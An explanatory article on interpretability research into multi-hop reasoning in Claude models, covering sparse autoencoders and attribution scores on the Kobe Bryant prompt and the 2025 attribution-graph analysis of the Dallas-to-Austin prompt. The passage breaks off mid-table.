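# Intermediate-concept features on multi-step questions in Scaling Monosemanticity

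## How features inside Claude 3 Sonnet were found and scored

A large language model can often give a one-word answer to a question that a person would work through in steps. For example, a capable model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person who did not know the answer by heart would first recall that Dallas is in Texas, and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model may compute similar steps internally, or it may have learned the whole association during training and produce "Austin" without using the fact that Dallas is in Texas. The output is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking inside the model.

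In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic broke the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized production model, into millions of components that people can often name. They then used two scores, attribution and the ablation effect, to identify the components that pushed the model towards a particular answer, notably on a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball.

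### Two-hop questions

The Dallas question is a two-hop question because answering it requires two facts, joined through an entity that the question does not name. That entity, Texas, is the intermediate entity, or "bridge entity" in many papers. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, write such questions as nested functions. Their example is the mother of the singer of "Superstition". The first relation, $r_1$, leads from the song, $e_1$, to its singer, Stevie Wonder, and the second, $r_2$, leads from him to his mother, Lula. The answer is $r_2(r_1(e_1))$, and the intermediate entity is $r_1(e_1)$.

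*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes two hops as the canonical case in research on multi-step question answering, but chains can be longer. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) counts hops as the number of facts a model must combine to reach the answer, and tests open models on chains of up to six hops with written reasoning switched off. With written reasoning on, a model can write "Dallas is in Texas" and use that sentence for the second step, so the intermediate entity appears in its output.

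Whether a model infers an answer or recalls it affects how easily the model can be edited. Suppose Texas moved its capital to Houston and an engineer edited that one fact in the model. If the model infers the answer to the Dallas question through Texas, the answer should change too. If it recalls the answer directly, it will still answer "Austin", and the engineer would have to edit that answer and every other stored combination separately. Yang and colleagues make this point about model editing in general. They also doubt that a model uses only one method, since it may combine several routes, from shallow word co-occurrence to genuine composition. Evidence that Texas plays a part therefore does not rule out the model also using a shortcut, meaning a route that bypasses the intermediate entity.

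### The residual stream

If Claude does work out an intermediate entity, researchers can look for it in the residual stream. A transformer, the type of network behind Claude, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position. These vectors make up the residual stream. Each vector begins as an embedding that depends only on the token, and each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, while MLP layers, which consist of artificial neurons, process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one raw score for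 each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

Layers pass information to each other only through the residual stream, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. So if early layers derive Texas from Dallas and late layers derive Austin from Texas, the stream between them should contain a representation of Texas.

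Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space of the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. The individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning, and the natural candidate for a concept is a direction, a particular mix of many coordinates, rather than a single one. In a large model, the stream can have tens of thousands of coordinates.

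### Sparse autoencoders

Neurons are not much easier to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspected the cause was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. The directions overlap slightly, but the scheme can still work because only a few of the concepts occur in any one piece of text.

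A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to undo this mixing. Researchers train it to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few active features out of a very large set, where each feature is one direction. Templeton and colleagues took the residual stream vector $\mathbf{x}$, rescaled it so that its average squared length equals its number of dimensions, and approximated it with $F$ features:

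$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

The vector $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ and gives its direction in the stream. The number $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly the feature is active, and $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$ is a fixed offset. A second set of weights, the encoder, computes the activity from the stream:

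$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so a feature is either off or positive. Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\,\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}\rVert_2\right]$$

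The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty on total feature activity, with a weight $\lambda$ that Templeton and colleagues set to 5. Because there are far more features than dimensions, the autoencoder could rebuild the same vector in endless ways, and the penalty favors those with few active features. The penalty multiplies each $f_i$ by the length of its decoder vector. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by making $f_i$ tiny and the decoder vector long, without becoming any sparser. For the same reason, the paper defines a feature's activation as $f_i$ times that length, and its direction as the decoder vector scaled to length one.

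The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, which means the autoencoder underestimates nonzero activations. Templeton and colleagues believed that this significantly harmed their autoencoders. Anthropic has since changed its method, and in January 2025 Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues described a newer set-up that includes a trainable threshold for each feature.

The autoencoder learns features without being told which concepts to look for. A person or another language model then names a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and finding what they have in common. For example, a feature whose strongest examples all mention the Golden Gate Bridge is named the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The name describes what activates the feature but does not establish that the model uses it. Templeton and colleagues warn that a feature could respond consistently to a concept and yet have no function.

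### The three dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Their dictionaries, or sets of features, contained 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features, rounded in the paper to 1, 4 and 34 million. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active over a sample of ten million tokens, compared with 35% in the middle-sized dictionary and 2% in the smallest.

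The middle layer was a compromise. The residual stream is smaller than an MLP layer, so training on it takes less compute, and the researchers expected the middle of the model to hold the more abstract concepts. They also hoped to avoid a problem they call cross-layer superposition, in which a model spreads one feature over several layers. The residual stream sums the outputs of all earlier layers, so it combines the parts of a feature that those layers wrote, but not the parts that later layers add.

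On two-hop questions, a middle-layer dictionary may miss the intermediate entity if the model has finished with it before the halfway point or only reaches it afterwards. (Cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic used in 2025, work on many layers together.) A concept may also lie partly or wholly in the variance that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. A missing Texas feature would therefore be weak evidence that the model did not use Texas as an intermediate step.

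### Two scores for a feature's influence

With up to a few hundred features active at every token, most of them are bound to be irrelevant to any given answer. Both of the paper's scores measure relevance by the same yardstick, a difference between two logits. The researcher picks the correct answer and a baseline token, an alternative answer against which to measure the model's preference:

$$L = \text{logit}(\text{answer}) - \text{logit}(\text{baseline})$$

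For the Dallas question, the answer is "Austin" and the baseline might be "Sacramento". A feature that makes the model more likely to name any city raises both logits about equally, so its effect cancels in the difference, while the effect of a feature that favours Austin in particular remains. The choice of baseline therefore determines which effects the scores measure. The paper also allows the average logit over all tokens as the baseline, which cancels much less of the general effect.

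The ablation effect is the more direct of the two scores. The researcher runs the model on the prompt up to the middle layer, sets one feature to zero at one token position, runs the later layers on the altered stream and measures $L$ again. The ablation effect is the drop in $L$, which is positive if the feature supported the answer. In their steering experiments, which force features to artificial values, Templeton and colleagues alter one feature in the autoencoder's reconstruction and add the reconstruction error back unchanged. Ablation done this way subtracts only that feature's term from the stream and leaves the rest alone, including the part that the autoencoder cannot explain.

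Zero is a more natural value for a feature than for most parts of a network. *AtP* (2024), a Google DeepMind paper on a related method, leaves zero-ablation out of its tests because it may set a component to a value that the component never takes.

Ablation sets a feature to zero, which is the usual value for a sparse feature. The result is still artificial, because features with related meanings are often active together and ablation removes only one of them.

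An ablation effect shows only that the answer depended on the feature, not that the feature is enough to produce the answer. Nanda draws this distinction in *Attribution Patching* and considers evidence of sufficiency much stronger.

Attribution estimates the same drop without rerunning the model for each feature. It uses the gradient of $L$ with respect to the middle-layer stream, which records how fast $L$ would change if one nudged each coordinate slightly. With $a_i$ for the feature's activation and $\mathbf{d}_i$ for its decoder vector at length one, the score is

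$$\text{attribution}_i = a_i\,\left(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}L\right)$$

The dot product gives the change in $L$ per unit of the feature, so multiplying it by the activation gives a linear estimate of the effect of setting the feature to zero. This is a version of Nanda's attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing an activation with its value on a second, contrasting prompt. Templeton and colleagues replace it with zero instead, so they need no second prompt.

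Attribution takes far less computation than ablation, because a single backward pass, which computes the gradients, serves every feature at every position. Ablation needs a separate forward pass for each feature at each position, so a 15-token prompt with 300 active features per token would take 4,500 passes. For the attention heads of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, Nanda put the speed-up at about 30,000 times on a 100-token prompt. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) still start from this trade-off between speed and accuracy in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They propose measuring a few components exactly and using the errors found there to correct the other estimates.

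### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose the residual stream had only three coordinates, and a Texas feature had the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and an activation of 4 at the token "Dallas". Suppose also that the gradient of the Austin-minus-Sacramento logit difference at that position was (0.3, 0.7, 0.4). The dot product is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, so each unit of the feature's activation adds about half a logit to the difference. The feature's attribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2.

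Now suppose that the feature affects the answer through one neuron in a later layer, which is inactive until the feature's activation passes 1. The logit difference is 3 up to that point, and each further unit of activation adds 0.5. With the feature at 4, the difference is 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5. With the feature at zero, it is 3. The ablation effect is therefore 1.5. The attribution of 2 was too high because the gradient at 4 doesn't reflect the threshold at 1.

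A ceiling on a neuron's response distorts attribution more than a threshold does. If the same neuron also stopped responding once the activation passed 3, the gradient at 4, and therefore the attribution, would be zero, although ablation would still lower the answer's logit by 0.5 × 2 = 1. A search by attribution alone would miss the feature. Nanda worries more about such misses than about false alarms, which an exact test can remove later. Attention layers can saturate in a similar way. For a closer approximation, Templeton and colleagues recommend the refinement in *AtP* (2024), which adjusts for this saturation.

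In a real model, the bend in the curve comes from thousands of units. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) treat attribution patching as the first term of a Taylor series and trace most of its error to the second term, the curvature of the network downstream of the change. That curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the component itself and could hardly be predicted from it, so inspecting the component is a poor way to detect a bad estimate. Accuracy also depends on the size of the change. Nanda found the approximation decent for small pieces, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for a whole residual stream. A single feature is a small piece of the stream, so the method should be better suited to it, though any particular score could still be wrong.

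Nanda meant attribution patching to generate hypotheses for more rigorous tests, and Templeton and colleagues often used it that way, to narrow down which features to ablate. But for the case studies in the paper, they ablated every active feature.

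## The Kobe Bryant experiment and what it measured

Templeton and colleagues tried the two scores on the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, so the correct continuation is "Sacramento", which Claude 3 Sonnet predicts. The baseline token was "Albany", the capital of New York State. Among capitals with one-token names, it was the model's most likely continuation other than "Sacramento".

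The question takes more than two hops. A person would go from Bryant to Los Angeles, then to California, then to Sacramento, perhaps recalling the name of Bryant's team on the way. This requires three or four facts and at least two intermediate entities. The paper calls the example "multi-step inference".

### The five features

The five features with the largest ablation effects were those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, all from the smallest of the three dictionaries. The same five features had the largest attributions, in a different order.

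Halfway through the network, the residual stream already contained features for the Lakers, Los Angeles and California, none of which the prompt mentions. A person would think of these on the way to the answer, and removing any one of the three features weakened the model's preference for Sacramento over Albany. Features for Bryant and capitals also mattered, which is unsurprising because the prompt mentions both.

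### Why activation was a poor guide

A search through the most active features would probably have missed these three. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation across the prompt, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. Three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution.

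The paper's other case study uses the prompt 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels', with "sad" as the answer and "happy" as the baseline token. By either score, the top two features were one for wanting to be alone, active from the word "alone" onwards, and one for sadness, active on "John feels".

Several of the most active features respond to the token that marks the start of a text. Among the rest, the most active was again the one for wanting to be alone, and the next two respond to "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone". Those two reflect the prompt's wording, while the sadness feature reflects something the model has inferred from it. Templeton and colleagues conclude that the model had partly predicted John's mood by the middle layer, but later layers would still process what John said.

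Across the John prompt and the Bryant prompt, ablation effects had a correlation of .81 with attribution and .12 with activation. The squares of these correlations show that attribution accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in ablation effects, and activation for between 1% and 2%. The researchers chose both prompts by hand, so the agreement between attribution and ablation could be weaker on other prompts.

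### The Boston control and the authors' caveats

The researchers used a second prompt to check whether the California and Los Angeles features affect the answer to any question about Bryant, simply because they are related to him. This prompt asks for the biggest rival of the team Bryant played for, and the expected answer is "Boston", the first word of "Boston Celtics".

The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest ablation effects, followed by features for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features had little effect. This makes sense, because naming the rival of Bryant's team requires knowing which team he played for, but not which state that team plays in.

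Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt "somewhat cherry-picked". With other baseline tokens, some of the top features were less closely related to the answer and concerned trivia questions or places in general. The researchers suspect that these features lead the model to name a city rather than continue with a tautology (the capital of the state where Bryant played is the capital of the state where Bryant played). Using Albany as the baseline hides most of this effect because Albany is also a city.

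On some other prompts, the method found no interesting intermediate steps, and the top features mostly concerned the output or low-level details of the input. The researchers suspect that in those cases the model did most of the relevant computation before or after the middle layer. Preliminary results from autoencoders at other layers did reveal intermediate steps in various other computations. The researchers do not say how many prompts they tried or how many worked, so the experiment does not show how often Sonnet represents intermediate entities this way.

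### Analysis: do the five features form a chain?

The measurements do not establish that the features are ordered from Bryant to Los Angeles to California to Sacramento. The problems below come from the design of the experiment and go beyond the caveats in the paper.

Both scores measure a feature's effect on the answer, not on other features, so any causal link between the features is the reader's inference. Ablation could not have detected an effect of the Los Angeles feature on the California feature, because both belong to the same layer. By the time the researcher sets one to zero, the model has already computed the other, and its value stays the same. Any effect the Los Angeles feature has on "Sacramento" must therefore reach the answer by some other path. Later layers might use it to work out California again, or it might favour "Sacramento" directly.

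The experiment also doesn't show what happened before the middle layer. The model may have derived California from Los Angeles, as the chain requires, or it may have recalled the Lakers, Los Angeles and California in parallel, as three facts associated with Bryant's name. The same five features could rank highest in either case.

A small network provides a clear example of how a plausible chain can be wrong. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find a given digit of a number $N$ in base $B$. The digit's position is $D$, counting from zero on the right, and the answer is

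$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For example, 255 in base 16 has the digit 15 in position 1. The formula suggests a series of steps: compute $B^D$, divide $N$ by it, round down and take the remainder.

The trained models got 99.83% of test cases right. Linear probes, which are simple readouts trained on a model's activations, could recover both $B^D$ and the quotient from the residual stream at the token for $D$. Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions read from that token with the corresponding values from another prompt. No answer changed when the other prompt had a different $N$ or $B$, although the quotient depends on both, but 99.84% of the answers changed to match when it had a different $D$. So the answer positions used that token only for $D$ and did not use the quotient stored there.

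The Bryant features have stronger support than those probe results, because ablating the features changed the model's preference. The example is still relevant to the links between the features, since finding every expected step inside a model does not show that the model carries out the steps in the expected order.

Emmanuel Ameisen designed the Bryant example with Joshua Batson. Speaking about features in general in a 2025 Latent Space interview, *The Utility of Interpretability*, Ameisen compared a list of active features to a brain scan, or "a bag of features", which doesn't show how one feature led to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues set out to connect features in *Circuit Tracing*, published that year.

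Using Albany as the comparison causes a separate problem. Any feature that favours California over New York will score well, whether or not it is a step in a chain. Texts about Los Angeles or the Lakers presumably mention Sacramento more often than Albany, so both features could have a positive ablation effect through word association alone, which would make them part of a shortcut.

The capitals feature is harder to explain this way. If it increased the scores of all capitals equally, its effect would cancel between Sacramento and Albany. Its large effect suggests that later layers combine "capital" with information about California. This is some evidence for the last hop, from California to its capital, but it doesn't show how the model got to California.

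The Boston control only partly addresses the objection. It shows that the California and Los Angeles features do not matter for every question about Bryant, but it changed the answer as well as the question. A feature that generally favours Californian words would not make "Boston" more likely, so it would drop out of the ranking even if its effect on "Sacramento" came from word association alone. A better control would keep a Californian answer but make the state unnecessary, for instance by asking which city Bryant played in. If the California feature still had a large effect there, its role in the original prompt would look more like a general association.

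Ablation cannot show that a feature is sufficient, so a further test would be to turn one on. Elsewhere in the paper, Templeton and colleagues did this with a feature for addition. They gave Sonnet a short program that multiplies 1 by 2 and forced the feature to five times its maximum activation. Sonnet output 3, with an explanation that the function returns the sum of its inputs. The equivalent test for the Bryant prompt would be a swap intervention, which replaces California with another state to see whether the answer becomes that state's capital. The researchers did not run one in 2024.

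### What the labels leave out

The features' names may also be misleading. The California feature is most active on text that follows the word "California", rather than on the word itself. The strongest examples for the Los Angeles feature include phone numbers with the area codes 323 and 213 and web addresses at UCLA, a university in the city. The paper calls it both "a Los Angeles feature" and "the Los Angeles area code feature", and the shorter name makes it sound much more like a step in the reasoning.

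Such labels can also be a poor guide to a feature's effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition but promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

They also tested labels systematically by amplifying a feature, letting the model write, and asking a second language model to pick the resulting texts out of three sets, using only the feature's label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. For residual stream features in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, the second model chose correctly 49.2% of the time with labels based on the most activating texts, and 56.5% of the time with labels based on the words that the feature's direction promotes.

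Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a similar split in two Gemma-2 models between features that mainly track the input and features that mainly push the output towards particular words. Few features do both. The first kind was common in the first half of the network, and the second in the last third. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, and Arad and colleagues suggest that they may play intermediate roles. That suggestion fits the hope of finding intermediate steps halfway through Sonnet, but the low scores also mean that it is hard to check what such a feature represents from either the input or the output.

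A misleading label would change what the ablation result means, although the feature would still affect the answer. If the Los Angeles feature actually represents contact details in southern California, its effect is weaker evidence that the model used the city as an intermediate entity. Templeton and colleagues mention that a feature's effects could differ from what its activations suggest, but report that they had seen no evidence of this.

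### Other dictionaries and missing features

The ranking also depends on the dictionary's size. Templeton and colleagues found a single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary, which split into two more specific features in the middle-sized one and eleven in the largest. If the California feature splits similarly, each part might have only a small ablation effect, and all of them could fall outside the top five without any change in how the model gets its answer.

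The effect of ablating a feature can also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports ablations of features tied to single tokens in six language models, using three families of autoencoders. Ablating such a feature lowered its token's logit, but a token could depend heavily on its feature in one family and hardly at all in another.

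Some concepts have no feature of their own in any of Sonnet's dictionaries. Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. How often a concept appears in the training data largely determines whether it gets a feature. The researchers estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Kobe Bryant, Los Angeles and California are all common topics, so their features are unusually easy to find.

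A concept without its own feature can be represented by a combination of other features. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for large non-capital cities and a feature for places in New York State would together identify New York City. This is another reason not to assume that a missing feature means a missing step.

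## The 2025 attribution graph: from Dallas to Texas to Austin

The Bryant experiment did not measure the links between features. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on a method for measuring them. Ameisen and colleagues describe the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model. The paper's introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". For a single prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the active features and their estimated effects on each other and on the output.

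### Cross-layer transcoders

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations at one layer into features, but it doesn't show how the model computed those activations. MLP layers lie between a feature in one layer and a feature in a later one, and their neurons respond non-linearly, so the first feature's effect on the second depends on whatever else is active. A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to produce an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features can replace the neurons.

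In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ for the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations are

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right)$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values as they are. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up the contributions of features from that layer and every earlier one:

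$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Training minimizes the squared error $\lVert\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}-\mathbf{y}^{\ell}\rVert^2$, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The CLT for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers, of which an average of 235 were active per token. Its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%.

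Features in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can write to many layers, which shortens the paths in the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer contained a seven-step path of Copenhagen features that passed the same information along. The CLT merged them into features in the first layer.

### Building the graph

For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, in which CLT features replace the MLP neurons. At each layer and token position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from the others, and the scaling factors in the normalization steps. Both keep the values they had when the real model processed the prompt. With these changes, the replacement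 model gives exactly the same output as the real one on that prompt.

With the non-linear parts either replaced or frozen, a feature's direct effect on a later feature is linear. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the routes from one to the other through the residual stream and the frozen attention layers. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold.

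In an invented example, a Texas feature has a threshold of 2 and three incoming edges. A Dallas feature with an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.6 contributes 3, a feature for the word "state" contributes 1, and an error term contributes −0.5. The total is 3.5, so the Texas feature is active. Without the Dallas feature, the total would be 0.5 and the Texas feature would be inactive.

An edge in the 2025 graph can end at another feature as well as at the answer, and its weight is exact within the replacement model, whereas the 2024 attribution score only approximates a feature's effect on the answer.

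The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute values of the edge weights and scale them so that the edges into each node sum to one. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these scaled weights, the influence of each node on each other node, over paths of every length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

The $A^2$ term covers two-step paths, such as one from Dallas through Texas to Austin. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which removes about nine nodes in ten. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

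The last step is to group features by hand into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed, so the grouping depends on judgment. In the Dallas graph, the "Texas" supernode combines features for various Texas-related contexts, including one for the state's law and government. The "say Austin" supernode includes a feature that is active on landmarks in central Texas. It belongs there because its strongest direct effect is to promote the token "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention.

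### The Dallas graph

The simplified graph has two branches. In one, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, with some contribution from features for the word "state". In the other, features for the word "capital" activate a group called "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas and "say a capital" features together promote "Austin", directly and by activating the "say Austin" features.

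The graph thus links the entity in the question to the intermediate entity. It also contains a shortcut edge directly from Dallas to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku performs genuine two-step reasoning on this prompt and also uses the shortcut. They found such parallel routes in almost every prompt they investigated.

### Constrained patching

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. Changing features is harder with a CLT than with an autoencoder because a CLT feature writes to several layers, and what it writes to one layer may already influence the next. Adding its contribution at every layer as the model runs could count the same effect twice.

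Constrained patching solves this by calculating the altered MLP outputs once, before the run, and holding them fixed up to a chosen layer. After that layer, the model computes its MLP outputs as usual. The attention patterns stay frozen throughout.

Up to the chosen layer, direct effects must match the graph because the experiment uses the same linear weights. If the graph has an edge from Dallas to Texas, suppressing Dallas may therefore lower the Texas features almost automatically. Effects in later layers do test the graph, because other mechanisms in Haiku could outweigh them or the indirect links could be missing. Lindsey and colleagues trust changes in the model's output most, since these are easy to interpret and aren't guaranteed by the shared weights.

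### Inhibiting one group at a time

Lindsey and colleagues set each of five feature groups in turn to −2 times its original activation, a stronger intervention than ablation. Ameisen and colleagues explain that setting features to zero is often not enough to change the output, probably because the features capture only part of each mechanism. Without intervention, Haiku gave "Austin" a probability of 98%.

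- **Dallas:** the Texas and "say Austin" features fell to zero, while the other groups kept at least 88% of their activity. The top answers were "Albany" (34%) and "Sacramento" (33%).
- **Capital:** "say a capital" and "say Austin" fell to 5% or less. The top continuation was "Texas", at 66%.
- **Say a capital:** "say Austin" fell to 18%, and "Texas" was again the top continuation, at 76%.
- **Texas:** "say Austin" fell to 21% and the other groups barely changed. "Austin" fell to 6%, and no continuation had more than 11%.
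- **State:** "Austin" remained at 91%, although activity in one other group fell to 41%.

The Dallas result is good evidence for the first hop, from Dallas to Texas. Without the Dallas features, Haiku still named a state capital but no longer the right one, as one would expect if "Dallas" supplies the state and "capital" supplies the type of answer. In the two complementary experiments, which suppressed the request for a capital but left the Texas features active, Haiku mostly said "Texas" instead of "Austin".

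The Texas result fits this explanation less well. Haiku's probability was spread over words such as "located" and "not", but if the only missing information were the state, Haiku should again have named other capitals. One possible reason is that strongly negative Texas features and intact Dallas features never occur together in normal use.

### Swapping Texas for another place

For the swap interventions, the researchers built graphs for similar prompts about other places. The prompt about the state containing Oakland, for example, gave them a group of California features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they set the Texas features to −2 times their original activation and activated the features for the other place.

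| City in the other prompt | Features activated | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

A swap is stronger evidence than an ablation because it tests for a particular new answer. Ablation can lower the probability of "Austin" simply by disrupting the model, so the drop is consistent with many explanations. Disruption alone would be very unlikely to produce the matching capital in all five swaps. The swaps suggest that the later part of the network can perform the second hop of the question, producing the capital of whichever place it receives.

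Replacing the Texas features with California features doesn't test the first hop, because it replaces that hop's result. It also doesn't entirely rule out word association, since California features could promote "Sacramento" whatever the question. The inhibition results make that less likely, because the Texas features promoted "Austin" much less once the researchers suppressed the features for the request for a capital. Activating the California features on a prompt that asks for a state's largest city would test this more directly.

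The last three swaps needed four times the strength of the first two. Lindsey and colleagues note that these three places are not US states and suggest that the features for them may fit less naturally into the mechanism for this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge choosing such strengths by trial and error and often activating features well above their typical levels. The 8× results are therefore better evidence of what Haiku can do with such a signal than of what it normally does.

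The swaps also don't measure how much the shortcut contributes to the answer. The Dallas features remained active in all five swaps, so the shortcut was still available, yet "Sacramento" reached 97% with the California features. The negative Texas features may have cancelled the shortcut's effect, because they also pushed against "Austin". Measuring the shortcut's contribution would require blocking only the route through Texas, without also pushing against "Austin".

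### Limits of the method

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, which the researchers call a biased sample. They present these cases only as proof that a mechanism exists in a particular context. They think such a method, like a microscope, is best judged by the discoveries it makes possible. That is a reasonable defence of the tool, but it doesn't show how often Haiku answers two-hop questions this way.

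The error terms are another gap. They influence features but have no incoming edges, so a path cannot be traced back past one. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case where a user disguises a request for malware with odd capitalization and Haiku refuses. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error terms, so the refusal cannot be traced to its source in the graph. In the Dallas graph, the researchers found a readable mechanism despite the error terms, but they describe it as only part of the computation.

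Because attention is frozen, the graph doesn't explain why information moves between tokens. It can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to Dallas from there. On some prompts, this missing explanation is the most important part. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model recognized the correct option.

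In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues addressed this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Before normalization, the score that determines how much one position attends to another depends on the product of their two residual stream vectors. If sparse autoencoders break both vectors into features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues found features for correct answers that draw the model's attention to the right option. Steering those features towards another option changed Haiku's answer.

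The extension has two drawbacks. It uses autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer instead of a CLT, so effects that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear. It also explains individual attention scores better than it explains the competition between positions, which determines the final attention pattern.

The most basic limitation is that the replacement model may reach the same output as Haiku by different means. For example, in the Copenhagen graph built from separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph does not contain this interaction. The edge from Dallas to "say Austin" could similarly be a simplification by the CLT, and no published test isolates that edge in Haiku.

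Ameisen and colleagues measured the mismatch between an 18-layer research model and its replacement by making the same change in both. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. In a separate test on 20 prompts, the graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of ablation. The researchers conclude that their descriptions may be accurate at a coarse level but need to become more faithful in detail.

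The Dallas experiment still goes considerably further than the Bryant experiment, as the table below shows. Because the model, the prompt and the method all changed, the comparison is more useful for judging the strength of the evidence than for identifying differences between the models.

| | Bryant experiment (2024) | Dallas experiment (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
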